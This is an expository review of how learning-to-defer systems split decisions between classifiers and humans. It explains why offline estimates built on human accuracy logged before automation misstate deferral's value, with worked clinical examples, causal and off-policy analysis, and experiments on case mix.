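# Why human accuracy logged before automation misstates the value of deferring to humans

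## Deferral to humans and its evaluation from logged decisions

A deferral system divides decisions between a machine and a person. A rule called the deferral policy determines which cases the machine decides alone and which it passes to the person. Large online platforms moderate content this way, with software filtering out the obvious violations and human moderators reviewing what remains. Online merchants screen for fraud similarly, with a model handling most purchases and a small team of analysts reviewing the few per cent that look hardest.

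In a screening clinic, for example, a model might estimate the probability of disease from each scan. If the estimate is very low, the clinic records the scan as clear without a radiologist looking at it. Otherwise, a radiologist decides. If the model clears 700 of 1,000 scans, the other 300 are the deferred cases. Coverage, the share of cases the model decides alone, is then 70%. The clinic can raise coverage by letting the model clear scans with higher estimates, or lower it by requiring lower estimates.

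A deferral policy can also switch control moment by moment within a single task, as when a car steers itself on the motorway and hands control back to the driver at roadworks. In *Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans*, Balazadeh Meresht, De and colleagues (2020) study an algorithm that learns when to make such switches between machine and human agents.

The policy is only part of what the person reviewing deferred cases experiences. Two clinics could send the same 300 scans to their radiologists, but one might show the model's score beside each scan while the other hides it, and one might have worked this way for a week and the other for three years. "Automation regime" here means the whole arrangement: which cases people get, how many, what machine output they see, and how long this has lasted.

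The goal of deferral is complementarity, meaning that the human and machine together do better than either would alone. This requires that the two be good at different things and that the deferral policy can tell which of them is better suited to each case.

### Learning to defer

Classifiers that may decline to answer have been studied since the 1950s, but the older work largely leaves out the human who would answer instead. It assigns a constant penalty to declining, and the classifier should answer whenever its expected error is below that penalty. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) replaced the constant with the error of whoever decides next, and called the result learning to defer. Their example is a model that detects melanoma but is bad at detecting the non-pigmented kind. The older approach would pass those cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse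 at them, the model should answer despite its uncertainty and defer on cases where the doctor knows more.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, put the ideal policy in one line. For a case $x$ with true answer $Y$ and human answer $M$, defer when

$$P(M = Y \mid x) \;\ge\; \max_y P(Y = y \mid x).$$

The left side is the probability that the human is right on this case, and the right side is the highest probability any classifier could achieve from the same data. The human's probability can be higher because the human may have information the machine lacks. Much of the later work is about training a model to approximate this rule.

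### The standard offline evaluation

Before switching such a system on, a clinic would like to know whether it will help. The usual method needs no radiologist, only a record of what radiologists decided in the past. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should Predict?*, set it out clearly:

1. Collect past cases with three things attached: the input $x_i$ (the scan), one human answer $h_i$, and a true label $y_i$ from a better source, such as a consensus of several other radiologists.
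2. Run the model on every case to get a machine answer $m_i$ and a deferral score, which is higher the more the case looks like one for the human.
3. Choose a threshold. Below it the machine's answer counts as the team's answer, and above it the logged human answer does.
4. Compute the team's error rate,

$$\hat{L} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[(1-r_i)\,\mathbb{1}(m_i \ne y_i) + r_i\,\mathbb{1}(h_i \ne y_i)\Big],$$

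where $r_i$ is 1 for a deferred case and 0 otherwise, and $\mathbb{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 when the condition in brackets holds.

5. Move the threshold, repeat, and plot team accuracy against coverage.

In a made-up example, the clinic's model is right on 686 of the 700 scans it keeps, and past radiologists were right on 270 of the 300 it would defer, so the team's accuracy is 95.6%. If the model would have got 240 of those 300 right, its accuracy on all 1,000 scans is 92.6%. If the radiologists were right on 94% of all 1,000, the team is more accurate than either alone, and the clinic reports complementarity.

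Mozannar and Sontag used logged human answers to evaluate deferral on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs that about fifty crowdworkers each sorted into ten categories. They drew one worker's answer at random for each image to represent the human, which gave a human accuracy of 95.22%. Their best system reached 96.29%, with the machine classifying 51.67% of the images and getting 99.2% of those right. Those figures imply that the human was right on about 93% of the deferred images. Because the calculation uses people's answers to those same images, it accounts for their being harder than average. It does not account for the possibility that the same people would have answered differently had they been working with the machine. The system's gain over the human alone is about one percentage point, and a fall of a little over two points in human accuracy on the deferred images would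 cancel it.

Evaluating deferral from logged decisions is cheap, needs no new trial, and exposes no patient to a policy that might be bad. The same records can also be used to evaluate any number of policies. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues compared seven methods on the same sets of logged answers, over five random splits of each, without collecting new human answers. They found that the best coverage often lay between none and all of the cases, and concluded that deferral can achieve complementary performance "in practice". That phrase overstates the result, because nobody in the experiment received a deferred case.

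Medical researchers also work from records. *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms* used 272,008 consecutive mammograms from the Region of Southern Denmark, along with the original decisions of the two radiologists who had read each one independently and blinded. A 2026 chest radiograph study, *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence*, combined an AI's readings with those of one emergency physician. Counting a finding as present if either reader reported it caught 90.0% of true findings, but specificity (the share of negatives correctly identified) fell to 90.0%, from 97.0% for the AI alone. This rule combines readings rather than deferring to one reader, but the calculation has the same weakness. The study acknowledges that it simulated independent decisions, and that trust, automation bias or a wrong suggestion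 from the AI could change what a real physician does.

### The benchmark datasets

A few public datasets recur in this research. The details below come from Mozannar, Lang and colleagues and from *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026).

| Dataset | Task | Human answers | True label |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | Sort 10,000 small photographs into ten categories | About 50 crowdworkers per image | The original dataset's label |
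| Galaxy Zoo | Call a galaxy smooth or not smooth | 30 per image | Majority vote |
| Hate speech | Sort about 25,000 tweets into hate speech, merely offensive, or neither | 3 per tweet | Majority vote |
| Chest X-rays | Detect four conditions, such as a collapsed lung, in about 4,000 images | Several expert readers per image | Consensus |

None of these annotators knew of any deferral system. They worked through images or tweets that no model had filtered for them, and they saw no machine's opinion. Logged accuracy on these benchmarks is therefore accuracy under a regime with no automation in it, while the number a clinic needs is deployed accuracy, how often people are right on the deferred cases once the policy is running. (The hate speech data have a further quirk. The logged "human" is one of the three people whose majority vote defines the truth, so on any tweet with a majority a randomly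 drawn annotator agrees with the label at least two times in three.)

Some experiments use simulated humans instead of real ones. Madras and colleagues found real decision records hard to obtain, so they trained a second network to play the human, using data on criminal reoffending and patients' health. They gave this network extra information that the first model lacked. To simulate an "inconsistent" human, they flipped its answers with 30% probability on part of the population. Mozannar and Sontag used simple formulas to simulate experts on hate speech and X-rays. Simulated humans of this kind can be biased or erratic, but they cannot get bored or start to rely on the model.

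Evaluation has had less attention than training. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2024) calls it an overlooked area and treats it as a causal question about how much deferring changes accuracy, compared with letting the machine answer. If both human and machine answers exist for the deferred cases, they can be compared directly. If only the human answers exist, comparing cases just above and just below the deferral threshold gives an estimate for cases near it. This framework makes evaluation more rigorous, and the second method suits records from a system that is already running. But in both designs the human answers reflect the conditions under which they were given, and a clinic that has no deferral system yet has only answers given without one.

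### The fixed-human assumption

Filling in a person's logged answer for a deferred case is legitimate if their accuracy on that case is the same under every deferral policy. This fixed-human assumption still allows people to be biased, or better at some cases than others.

Both founding papers on learning to defer assume, with little discussion, that the deferral rule doesn't affect how the human decides. Madras and colleagues describe the human's decision function as "a fixed, unknown black-box" to which the machine should adapt. They remark that a real decision process may be interactive, even a kind of game, but their own model is a one-way cascade. Mozannar and Sontag model the human's answer as a random draw that depends on the case and its true label, but not on the deferral rule. Learning to defer thus kept this simplification from the older work, although it dropped the assumption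 that handing over a case always carries the same penalty.

It was a reasonable simplification to keep. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *A Bandit Model for Human-Machine Decision Making with Private Information and Opacity*, a paper first posted in 2020, were early in naming it, and they also showed what it buys. Their model has two players, a machine that advises and a human who acts, and both may have to learn from experience. Learning to defer is then a special case with two restrictions: the human is a fixed decision maker who does not learn, and the machine can only answer or defer. Under those restrictions the team's expected shortfall against the best available policy, after $T$ rounds, is at most

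$$\sqrt{8T(K+1)\ln N},$$

with $K$ possible answers and $N$ candidate policies for the machine. The logarithm means that the machine can choose among a great many policies at little cost. In the general problem the shortfall can grow with $\sqrt{TN}$, which amounts to trying policies one by one. (Fixing the human is not enough on its own to avoid this, if the machine may send any message it likes.) With a fixed human, whichever machine policy is better stays better, and nobody has to work out how the human will respond to it. Bordt and von Luxburg noted that most related work took the same route, although doctors who received alerts about cardiac arrest had reported learning over time how to read them.

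Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, approach the problem from fraud detection. They object that the standard way of training a deferral policy requires a human answer for every case, while analysts review perhaps 5% of purchases. Guessing the missing answers from the existing ones is risky because analysts get the purchases that are difficult for the model, not a random sample. They add that decision makers may change their behaviour as they learn, revise their beliefs or respond to outside events, and that learning to defer does not model these changes.

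The description still holds four years later. In April 2026 Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, wrote that most methods treat experts as "static oracles with constant performance". In August, Pesenti and colleagues called it a common assumption that human performance is independent of the deferral policy. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), from October, describes methods that add deferral to an existing model as offline supervised learning on a fixed dataset. In November, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, again described most existing systems as assuming fixed or stationary experts. These descriptions seem fair, even though researchers proposing a remedy have some reason to exaggerate how common the problem is, because *Who Should Predict?*, which proposes no such remedy, also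 models the human as "a fixed predictor". A few methods now do let human accuracy vary with fatigue or drift.

Mou and colleagues also reanalyzed CIFAR-10H and found nine annotators who had passed the dataset's attention checks but whose accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of their sessions. This is change over time, which differs from change caused by a policy. If people tire at the same rate before and after deployment, a log that averages over fresh and tired hours can still give the right estimate. The estimate goes wrong when the new policy changes the share of work people do while tired, or anything else that affects their accuracy.

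Human accuracy after automation can differ from the logged figures for several reasons. A policy that defers only certain cases changes how common each kind of case is, and people tend to miss targets more often when the targets are rare. People who see a machine's answer may follow it when it is wrong, or gather less information of their own. They also become worse at catching rare events after long stretches of monitoring. A change in the number of cases changes how tired people are and how long they can spend on each one, which can raise or lower their accuracy. Someone who takes over partway through a task may not know what has happened so far. People who have relied on a machine for months may also lose some of the unaided skill that the old records measured.

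## How a change in human accuracy distorts the estimated value of deferral

All of these changes enter the offline calculation at the same point, as a difference between logged and deployed accuracy on the deferred cases. That makes the resulting error easy to work out. Let $d$ be the deferral rate, the share of cases that go to the human. Let $M$ be the human margin: logged human accuracy minus machine accuracy, averaged over the deferred cases. Deferral changes nothing on the cases the machine keeps, so the predicted gain over letting the machine decide everything is

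$$d \cdot M.$$

Now suppose that once the policy is running, human accuracy on the deferred cases is lower than logged accuracy by an amount $\delta$. The true gain is

$$d \cdot (M - \delta).$$

The estimate is too high by $d\delta$, which is a fraction $\delta / M$ of the predicted gain. This fraction doesn't depend on the deferral rate, and even a small fall in accuracy can remove much of that gain when the margin is also small.

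### A worked example

In an example with 1,000 cases, the machine is right on 95% of 800 and 70% of the other 200, so alone it gets 900 right. In past records, people were right on 82% of those 200 and 88% of all 1,000. If the policy defers the 200 to people, the offline method gives the team an estimated 760 + 164 = 924 correct answers. That is 92.4%, compared with 90% for the machine alone and 88% for people alone, which looks like clear complementarity.

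Suppose people are 76% accurate on the 200 deferred cases after deployment. The team then gets 912 of 1,000 cases right, or 91.2%. This halves the gain over the machine alone, because $\delta$ is 6 points and $M$ is 12. The gain over people alone falls by only about a quarter, from 4.4 points to 3.2.

| Deployed human accuracy on the 200 | $\delta$ (points) | Team accuracy | Gain over machine alone (points) | Gain over people alone (points) |
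|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | −6 | 93.6% | 3.6 | 5.6 |
| 82% (as logged) | 0 | 92.4% | 2.4 | 4.4 |
| 76% | 6 | 91.2% | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| 70% | 12 | 90.0% | 0 | 2.0 |
| 60% | 22 | 88.0% | −2.0 | 0 |

The two gains respond differently because they come from different cases. The predicted gain over people alone comes entirely from the 800 cases the machine takes over, where its accuracy is 95% and theirs is 89.5%. Human accuracy on the other 200 cases would have to fall to 60% after deployment to cancel that gain. The gain over the machine alone comes entirely from those 200 deferred cases, and it disappears once human accuracy on them falls to 70%. At that point the team is still more accurate than the people who used to do all the work, but no more accurate than the machine alone. A before-and-after comparison with the old all-human process would therefore show an improvement even though deferral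 added nothing.

The human margin varies widely with coverage. On the CIFAR-10H photographs, Palomba and colleagues estimated it at about 1.9 percentage points when every image goes to the human, and 26.5 points when only about a tenth do. A two-point fall in human accuracy would eliminate the entire margin in the first case and less than a tenth of it in the second. High coverage can still be risky, because a policy that sends people only the hardest tenth is further from the logged conditions, so a large $\delta$ is more likely.

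### When people do better than their records

In the formula, $\delta$ can also be negative. In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) write human error on a case $x$ as $f(x,k)$, where $k$ is the effort spent on it, such as the doctors' total time or the number of doctors who look. If total effort is fixed, every case the machine takes over leaves more effort for the rest. A clinic that used to spend $c$ units of effort per case, and now sends only a share $\beta$ of cases to people, can spend $c/\beta$ on each of those. At 80% coverage, $\beta = 0.2$, so each case sent to people can get five times as much effort as before.

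The researchers tested this on photographs of the retina, which doctors use to detect eye disease caused by diabetes. The error rate was about 5.5% for the doctors, 4% for the algorithm, and roughly 3.5% when the images were divided well between them. Some of the improvement came from picking the right images, since the algorithm made no errors on about 40% of them. The rest came from reallocating the doctors' freed effort. The dataset had several doctors' independent grades for each image, so the researchers could measure what extra doctors add, but not what one doctor would do with extra time. The result is still an offline estimate that lets the number of doctors change but assumes each doctor grades as before.

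In the 1,000-case example, suppose the extra time raises radiologists' accuracy on the 200 deferred cases from 82% to 88%. The true gain over the machine alone is then 3.6 percentage points, but the offline method predicts only 2.4, a third less. A clinic comparing the predicted gain with radiologists' salaries might reject a worthwhile policy.

Because human accuracy depends on effort, the usual practice of moving a threshold along one fixed ranking of cases also becomes more complicated. Raghu and colleagues rank cases by $f(x, c/\beta) - g(x)$, where $g(x)$ is the machine's error, and give the machine the cases with the highest values. Since $\beta$ appears in the score, changing the coverage can reorder the cases. For example, people may be the better choice for an image that benefits a lot from a third doctor, but only when they have few images to read.

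### Choosing the policy on the same records

The calculation so far takes the policy as given, but in practice a clinic also uses the logs to choose the policy, which adds a second error. If human accuracy falls by $\delta$ on every deferred case, the ideal rule defers only where the logged margin is at least $\delta$. A threshold chosen on logged accuracy also defers cases with margins between zero and $\delta$, which the machine would handle more accurately.

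Split the 200 deferred cases into two halves, with logged human accuracy at 82% in both. In one half the machine is right 78% of the time, and in the other 62%. Offline, deferring all 200 scores 92.4%, and deferring only the second half scores 92.0%, so the clinic defers all 200. If deployed accuracy is 76% in both halves, deferring all 200 gives 91.2% and deferring only the second half gives 91.4%. The difference is just two cases in a thousand, but the clinic is paying people to read an extra hundred cases and getting a worse result for it. (If $\delta$ is negative the mistake reverses, and the clinic defers too few.)

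The offline method's error is $d\delta$, so it overstates the accuracy of the larger of these two policies by 1.2 points and of the smaller by 0.6. Choosing the policy with the highest score therefore tends to select one whose score is too high. This is a form of the winner's curse, in which the option with the highest of several uncertain estimates usually ranks first partly because of errors in its favour.

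The curse can be severe. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, studied policies that researchers evaluate with a model's guesses about what would have happened under other decisions. They found 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that reported gains from such data-driven policies, and all but two relied on guesses of this kind. They then simulated the assignment of refugees to cities, arranging the simulation so that no assignment could raise employment above what random assignment achieves. The standard method still reported gains of around 60%, similar to the 22–75% in published work on refugee matching. (This does not show that the published gains were false. After seeing the critique, one of the teams behind them produced new estimates that don't use a model's guesses.)

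The usual precaution is to choose the policy on one half of the data and evaluate it on the other. Bastani and colleagues show that this isn't enough when the models are systematically wrong, for example because they are too simple or because their training pulls uncertain predictions towards zero. Deferral benchmarks avoid part of this problem because they contain a real human answer for every case. A bank whose analysts reviewed 5% of purchases has to guess their answers for the rest, so it faces the whole problem. Splitting the data can't remove $\delta$ in either case, since both halves come from people working before automation.

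### Why reweighting the logs does not help

Statisticians have a well-developed set of methods for estimating the value of one policy from data logged under another, known as off-policy evaluation. It would be natural to expect them to solve this problem. The simplest is inverse probability weighting. It uses only those logged cases where the old process happened to do what the new policy would do, and counts each one more heavily the less likely that was:

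$$\hat V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\mathbb{1}(A_i = \pi(x_i))}{p(A_i \mid x_i)}\, R_i.$$

Here $A_i$ is who decided case $i$ in the past, $\pi(x_i)$ is who would decide it under the new policy, $p$ is the probability that the old process made that assignment, and $R_i$ is 1 if the decision was right. Doubly robust estimators also predict each outcome with a model and use the weights to correct the prediction errors. This makes the estimate less noisy when the predictions are good.

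These methods do correct for people reviewing some kinds of cases more often than others. Suppose people had reviewed only 60 of the 200 cases. They got 47 right out of 50 from the easier hundred and 7 right out of 10 from the harder hundred. The raw average is 54 out of 60, or 90%. Weighting each easy case by 2 and each hard case by 10 gives 164 out of 200, or 82%, which is the correct logged accuracy on all 200. But deployed accuracy is 76%, and the weights aren't designed to find that figure, because none of the 60 answers came from a person working under the new regime.

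*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists three conditions for off-policy evaluation, and a change in human accuracy after deployment violates one of the first two. Consistency means that an action's logged outcome matches the outcome the same action would produce under the new policy. Positivity means that every action the new policy might take had some chance of appearing in the log. Sequential exchangeability means that no unrecorded factor affects both the action and the outcome. If "a human decides" counts as the same action before and after deployment, consistency fails because the action now leads to different accuracy. If "a human decides under the new regime" counts as a separate action, positivity fails because that action never occurs in the log. Doubly robust estimators fail for the same reason, since they use the logged answers both to train their model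 and to correct it.

Similar problems arise in neighbouring areas of research. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (2026) considers people who receive a model's advice, and distinguishes this problem from ordinary off-policy evaluation because whether people comply depends on factors such as how effective they think the model is. *Off-Policy Evaluation with Strategic Agents via Local Disclosure* (2026) considers responses from the people being judged, rather than from the decision-makers as in deferral. For example, if a college gives test scores more weight, applicants put more effort into tests, so the college has to value its new policy on the applicants it will then have.

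Tasks that unfold over time are harder still to evaluate, because earlier choices about who is in control affect how the person performs later. Off-policy methods can account for this if the state (the facts recorded at each step) includes everything relevant from the past. For deferral, that means how much work the person has already done, who has held control, and for how long. Zhang and colleagues make human accuracy depend on accumulated workload. Mou and colleagues show that if accuracy drifts, the best rule depends on time as well as on the case, so the same scan might go to the radiologist in the morning and to the machine in the afternoon. But time is a poor substitute for workload when the policy sets the workload, because a radiologist who has read 30 scans by four o'clock is presumably less tired than one who has read 100.

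Adding these facts to the state shows which data the logs lack but doesn't supply them. Someone who has always driven unaided has never taken the wheel after twenty minutes as a passenger, so their records contain no example of it. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Algorithmic Triage*, Straitouri, Singla and colleagues (2021) recognise that switching control adds to a person's mental load and may worsen their decisions in ways that past data don't reveal. They therefore train in two stages, first on records of humans acting alone and then with the human and machine sharing the task. Their experiments used a simulated driving task, and for simplicity their model lets the human's action depend only on the current state, so they did not measure how real drivers respond to switching.

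### What a causal analysis can identify

Analysts can use the causal framework of Palomba and colleagues to determine exactly which quantity the data can provide. The framework uses potential outcomes, a standard way of defining causal effects. Each case has two potential outcomes. $T(0)$ is 1 if the machine would get the case right, and $T(1)$ is 1 if the human would. The effect of deferring the case is $T(1) - T(0)$. An analyst usually sees only one of the two outcomes, because only one party decides the case.

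In Palomba and colleagues' first scenario, the analyst has the human's answers on the deferred cases and the machine's answers on everything. An online platform could easily arrange this by running its model on the posts it sends to moderators. Averaging the difference between the human and machine outcomes over the deferred cases gives the effect of deferral on those cases. Palomba and colleagues prove that the team's gain in accuracy over the machine equals this average multiplied by the share of cases deferred. This product is $d \cdot M$ when the human answers come from old logs, and $d \cdot (M - \delta)$ when they come from the running system.

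The usual comparison of team and machine accuracy hides the effect of deferral on individual groups. On chest X-rays, that effect reached 26 points for male patients at 80% coverage. For female patients, it was smaller and indistinguishable from zero.

In the second scenario the machine's answers on deferred cases are missing, perhaps because an outside auditor has no access to them. The analyst then has to rely on the comparison around the threshold, a method known as regression discontinuity. If $K$ is the deferral score and $\kappa$ the threshold, the effect at the threshold is

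$$\lim_{k \downarrow \kappa} E[T \mid K = k] \;-\; \lim_{k \uparrow \kappa} E[T \mid K = k],$$

where $T$ is 1 if whoever decided the case got it right. Cases just above the threshold go to the human and cases just below go to the machine, but they are otherwise nearly alike, so a jump in accuracy reflects who decided. This requires that neither party's accuracy would itself jump at the threshold. Palomba and colleagues note that it might, if experts put extra effort into cases because the system deferred them.

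The jump should be about zero at the best threshold, because it makes no difference there whether the human or the machine takes the next case. Synthetic data showed this pattern. At the threshold, the human was 36 points worse than the machine when coverage was 20% and 49 points better when it was 60%. There was no significant difference at 40–50%, where team accuracy peaked. On real datasets, most of the estimates were too imprecise to distinguish from zero, partly because the test sets were small.

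Either method measures the effect of deferral under current conditions when it is applied to a running system. A clinic that has deployed the policy from the worked example and kept the machine's answers on the 200 deferred cases will find an effect of 76 − 70 = 6 points, which is correct. The same formula gives 12 points when applied to the old records. Palomba and colleagues base their estimates on real data on the old benchmark records, and they list the influence of deferral on human behaviour as future work.

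The clinic also can't learn from its running system what would happen under a different threshold, because regression discontinuity gives the effect only at the current one. Palomba and colleagues suggest that one could extend it by combining data from several thresholds, for instance from moderators who receive different amounts of content. But this works only if human accuracy at a given score is the same whichever threshold is in force. That fixed-human assumption is doubtful here because the moderators have different workloads.

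In a footnote, they also state an assumption common in causal inference, called no interference, which requires that the outcome for one case not depend on who decides the others. This is often reasonable in a drug trial, because one patient's pill doesn't affect another patient's blood pressure. It is harder to defend when one radiologist reads all the deferred scans. Suppose people beat the machine by 4 points on a batch of 100 borderline cases, but reading them makes people 5 points less accurate on another 100. Each borderline case looks worth deferring when considered alone, but deferring the whole batch results in one fewer correct answer overall.

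*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) raises the same objection to experiments on algorithmic advice. Many such experiments treat each defendant as a separate unit and show the judge risk scores for only some of them. But a judge tends to apply a consistent approach across cases, so even a randomized experiment of this kind doesn't show how the judge would decide with scores for every defendant.

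### Hidden confounding is a different problem

Some deferral methods described as robust to flaws in observational data address hidden confounding rather than $\delta$. Hidden confounding occurs when something missing from the records influenced both the human's choice and the outcome. It matters most when the decision is a choice of action, because the records then contain only the result of the action taken. In *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (2023), Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues use inverse probability weighting to learn from such records both what the machine should do and which cases to defer. Their method assumes no hidden confounding, an assumption Gao and Yin remove in *Confounding-Robust Deferral Policy Learning* (2025).

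Gao and Yin illustrate the problem with a small example, restated here in medical terms. Treatment A gives half of all patients a benefit of 2 and does nothing for the rest. Treatment B gives the rest a benefit of 1 and does nothing for the first half. Doctors use information they don't record to help tell the two groups apart, and they choose the right treatment 80% of the time, for an average benefit of 1.2. In the records, patients who received A had an average benefit of 1.6, because doctors mostly gave it to those it would help. A machine that gave A to everyone would achieve an average of only 1.0. An analyst who assumed that the patients who received A were typical would expect the machine to achieve 1.6, and would wrongly give it the doctors' cases.

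Their remedy is to set a limit, $\Gamma$, on how strongly the hidden information could have affected the doctors' choices, and assume the worst case within that limit. With $\Gamma = 4$, the right value here, the machine's worst-case benefit is 1.0, below the doctors' 1.2, so the method correctly leaves the patients with the doctors.

The doctors' 1.2, however, comes from the logged outcomes. Gao and Yin assume no interference and consider only settings where human and machine don't interact. If the doctors' accuracy fell from 80% to 60% when they worked alongside the system, their average benefit would be 0.9, less than the machine's 1.0. Raising $\Gamma$ can't reveal this, because it lowers the method's worst-case estimate for the machine and doesn't change the estimate for the doctors. Even if the doctors had written everything down, leaving no hidden confounding, the old records wouldn't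 show the drop in accuracy.

### The Lucas critique and performative prediction

Economists have argued about the general form of this problem for fifty years. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Lucas criticised fitting a model of the economy to past data and then using it to simulate new policies. Such a simulation is meaningful only if the relationships in the model stay the same under every policy. But those relationships summarise decisions that people make in light of the government's behaviour, and people will decide differently when that behaviour changes. A well-known example was the belief that a government could permanently lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation, because the two had moved in opposite directions in the past.

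Lucas stressed that the objection would hold even if economists knew the old relationships perfectly, and that success at short-term forecasting was no evidence that a model could evaluate policies. Both points apply to deferral, since a model may predict radiologists' logged answers very well on fresh cases from the same archive and still provide little evidence of how they would answer under a new regime. Lucas also expected people to adapt slowly in most cases, which suggests that a clinic checking accuracy in the first week after deployment could find nothing wrong. The analogy is imperfect, because Lucas had in mind people who revise their decisions to suit new circumstances, whereas a radiologist who misses things because of tiredness hasn't decided to miss them.

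Machine learning researchers have a more recent version. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study predictions that change what they predict, as when a bank judges a borrower risky, charges a higher interest rate, and so makes default more likely. They write $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that results from deploying a model $\theta$. The loss that matters is the model's loss on its own data, $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$. They distinguish this from the loss of a model $\theta$ on data that some other model $\theta_0$ produced:

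$$\mathrm{DPR}(\theta_0, \theta) = E_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_0)}\,\ell(Z; \theta).$$

Offline evaluation of deferral computes this second quantity, using the old regime in place of $\theta_0$. In the 1,000-case example, it gives an error rate of 7.6%, but the error rate after deployment is 8.8%.

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, distinguishes two kinds of change that a model can cause: covariate shift, where the mix of cases changes but the relationship between cases and outcomes stays the same, and concept shift, where that relationship changes. Reweighting can correct for covariate shift if the old records include some of each type of case. A fall in human accuracy on the same cases is concept shift.

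The standard response to performative effects is to retrain on new data after each deployment. For deferral, this would mean measuring human accuracy under the current policy, choosing a new threshold, and repeating. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the loss function is well behaved and the data don't change too much in response to the model. But it may converge to a policy that is the best choice only given the human accuracy it produces, when a quite different policy would lead to higher human accuracy and better team performance.

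Sühr, Samadi and Farronato (2024), in *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*, apply the idea to people who receive a machine's recommendations. In their model, the correct answer to a case stays fixed while the human's decision changes. They had 1,408 participants solve puzzles about packing the most valuable items into a knapsack, with suggestions of varying quality. Participants improved on the suggestions at many quality levels, but sometimes submitted a worse answer than the one suggested, even though the two were easy to compare. From these results, they estimated that performance would level off at about 92% of the maximum value if the machine were repeatedly retrained on people's answers. The experiment tested advice rather than deferral, but it is direct evidence that the quality of human decisions can depend on which model is in use.

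Perdomo and colleagues assume that deploying the same model at two different times produces the same data. Deferral may violate even this assumption. If people gradually lose skill, they will be less accurate on the deferred cases in the third year than in the first month, although the policy has not changed.

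## Which cases reach the human, and what the human is told about them

Before the screening clinic installed its model, its radiologists read every scan, and most showed no disease. Afterwards, they get a queue of harder scans, probably with a different share of disease. The clinic may also tell them that the model passed these scans on because its confidence was low.

Deferring harder cases does not by itself bias the offline estimate, because the estimate already uses people's answers to those same cases. If the radiologists' accuracy in the 1,000-case example falls from 88% on all scans to 82% on the deferred ones only because those scans are harder, $\delta$ is zero. To detect a real change, an experiment has to show people the same cases, or random draws from the same pool, under different conditions.

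The effect of selecting cases can easily be mistaken for a change in human accuracy. In *Human-AI Collaboration*, Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023) had 196 participants each sort 20 distorted photographs into 16 categories. Two groups received images that a deferral system had chosen for humans, and only one of these groups knew it. A third group received random images. The informed group got 84.5% right, the uninformed group 83.7%, and the group with random images 67.1%. Selection made the work easier here because the system compares its own confidence with a prediction of whether a human would be right. The machine alone got 60% of the delegated images and 75.8% of all the images right, and the human-AI team got 80.0% right.

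The 17-point gain is therefore not a measurement of $\delta$, since the groups saw different images. Hemmer and colleagues do offer a reason to think that $\delta$ could be negative. People who worked on delegated images reported more confidence in their own ability, and a statistical analysis attributed about a seventh of the gain to that confidence. If this is right, a set of images that suits people makes them a couple of points more accurate on any one image. But participants rated their confidence after doing the task, and images that are easy to recognise would raise confidence and accuracy together. (They were also more satisfied with the task, at about 3.6 on a five-point scale against 3.35. That might matter more over months of work than in a ten-minute experiment.)

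### Deferred cases that are mostly of one kind

Deferral policies can send people a very lopsided mix of cases. Pesenti and colleagues tested three methods: one defers the cases the classifier is least sure of, one compares the classifier's confidence with predicted human accuracy, and one trains the classifier and the deferral rule together. In their chest X-ray data, 3.21% of the training images showed a collapsed lung. At 90% coverage, the methods defer about a tenth of all cases, but they deferred 38–48% of the cases with a collapsed lung. If 3.21% of a clinic's patients had the condition, it would appear in 12–15% of the scans deferred to its radiologists.

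The researchers then made one class progressively rarer in the training data for other tasks. With galaxies, that class's share of the deferred images rose from about half to about 90% under two of the methods, and from 46% to 67% under the third. With tweets, its share reached about 90% under all three.

To test how this affects people, they asked 226 online participants to classify 150 galaxies as smooth or non-smooth. All of them read that an AI model had passed these images to a human, and none received feedback on their answers. One group saw equal numbers of each kind, another saw 90% smooth galaxies, and the third saw 90% non-smooth. All three groups' images came from the same two pools of 135, so a difference between groups in accuracy on smooth galaxies comes from a change in human performance, not from which images were selected.

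| Images shown | Accuracy on smooth | Accuracy on non-smooth | Accuracy on all images seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% smooth | 62% | 86% | 65% |
| Half and half | 72% | about 78% | 75% |
| 90% non-smooth | 79% | about 65% | 66% |

The two approximate figures can be derived from the others. People did worse on whichever kind of galaxy was common. Within each column for a single kind of galaxy, all differences between groups were statistically significant except the one between 72% and 79%.

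The mix had no significant effect on overall accuracy in the main analysis ($p = 0.735$), despite the fall from 75% to 65%, because that test gives the two kinds of galaxy equal weight. The plain average of the mostly smooth group's 62% and 86% is 74%, almost the same as in the balanced group. But people in the mostly smooth group saw nine smooth galaxies for every non-smooth one, so their losses on smooth galaxies counted for much more than their gains on the others. The mix did have an effect in a second analysis, which ignored the kind of galaxy ($p = 0.007$). The value of deferral depends on accuracy over the cases people receive, so the ten-point fall is the relevant result.

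The balanced group's logged answers, correctly adjusted for the new proportions, would have predicted accuracy of about 73% on the mostly smooth set and 77% on the mostly non-smooth set. Actual accuracy was 65% and 66%, so $\delta$ was about 8 and 11 points. These gaps are large compared with many of the human margins in the deferral literature.

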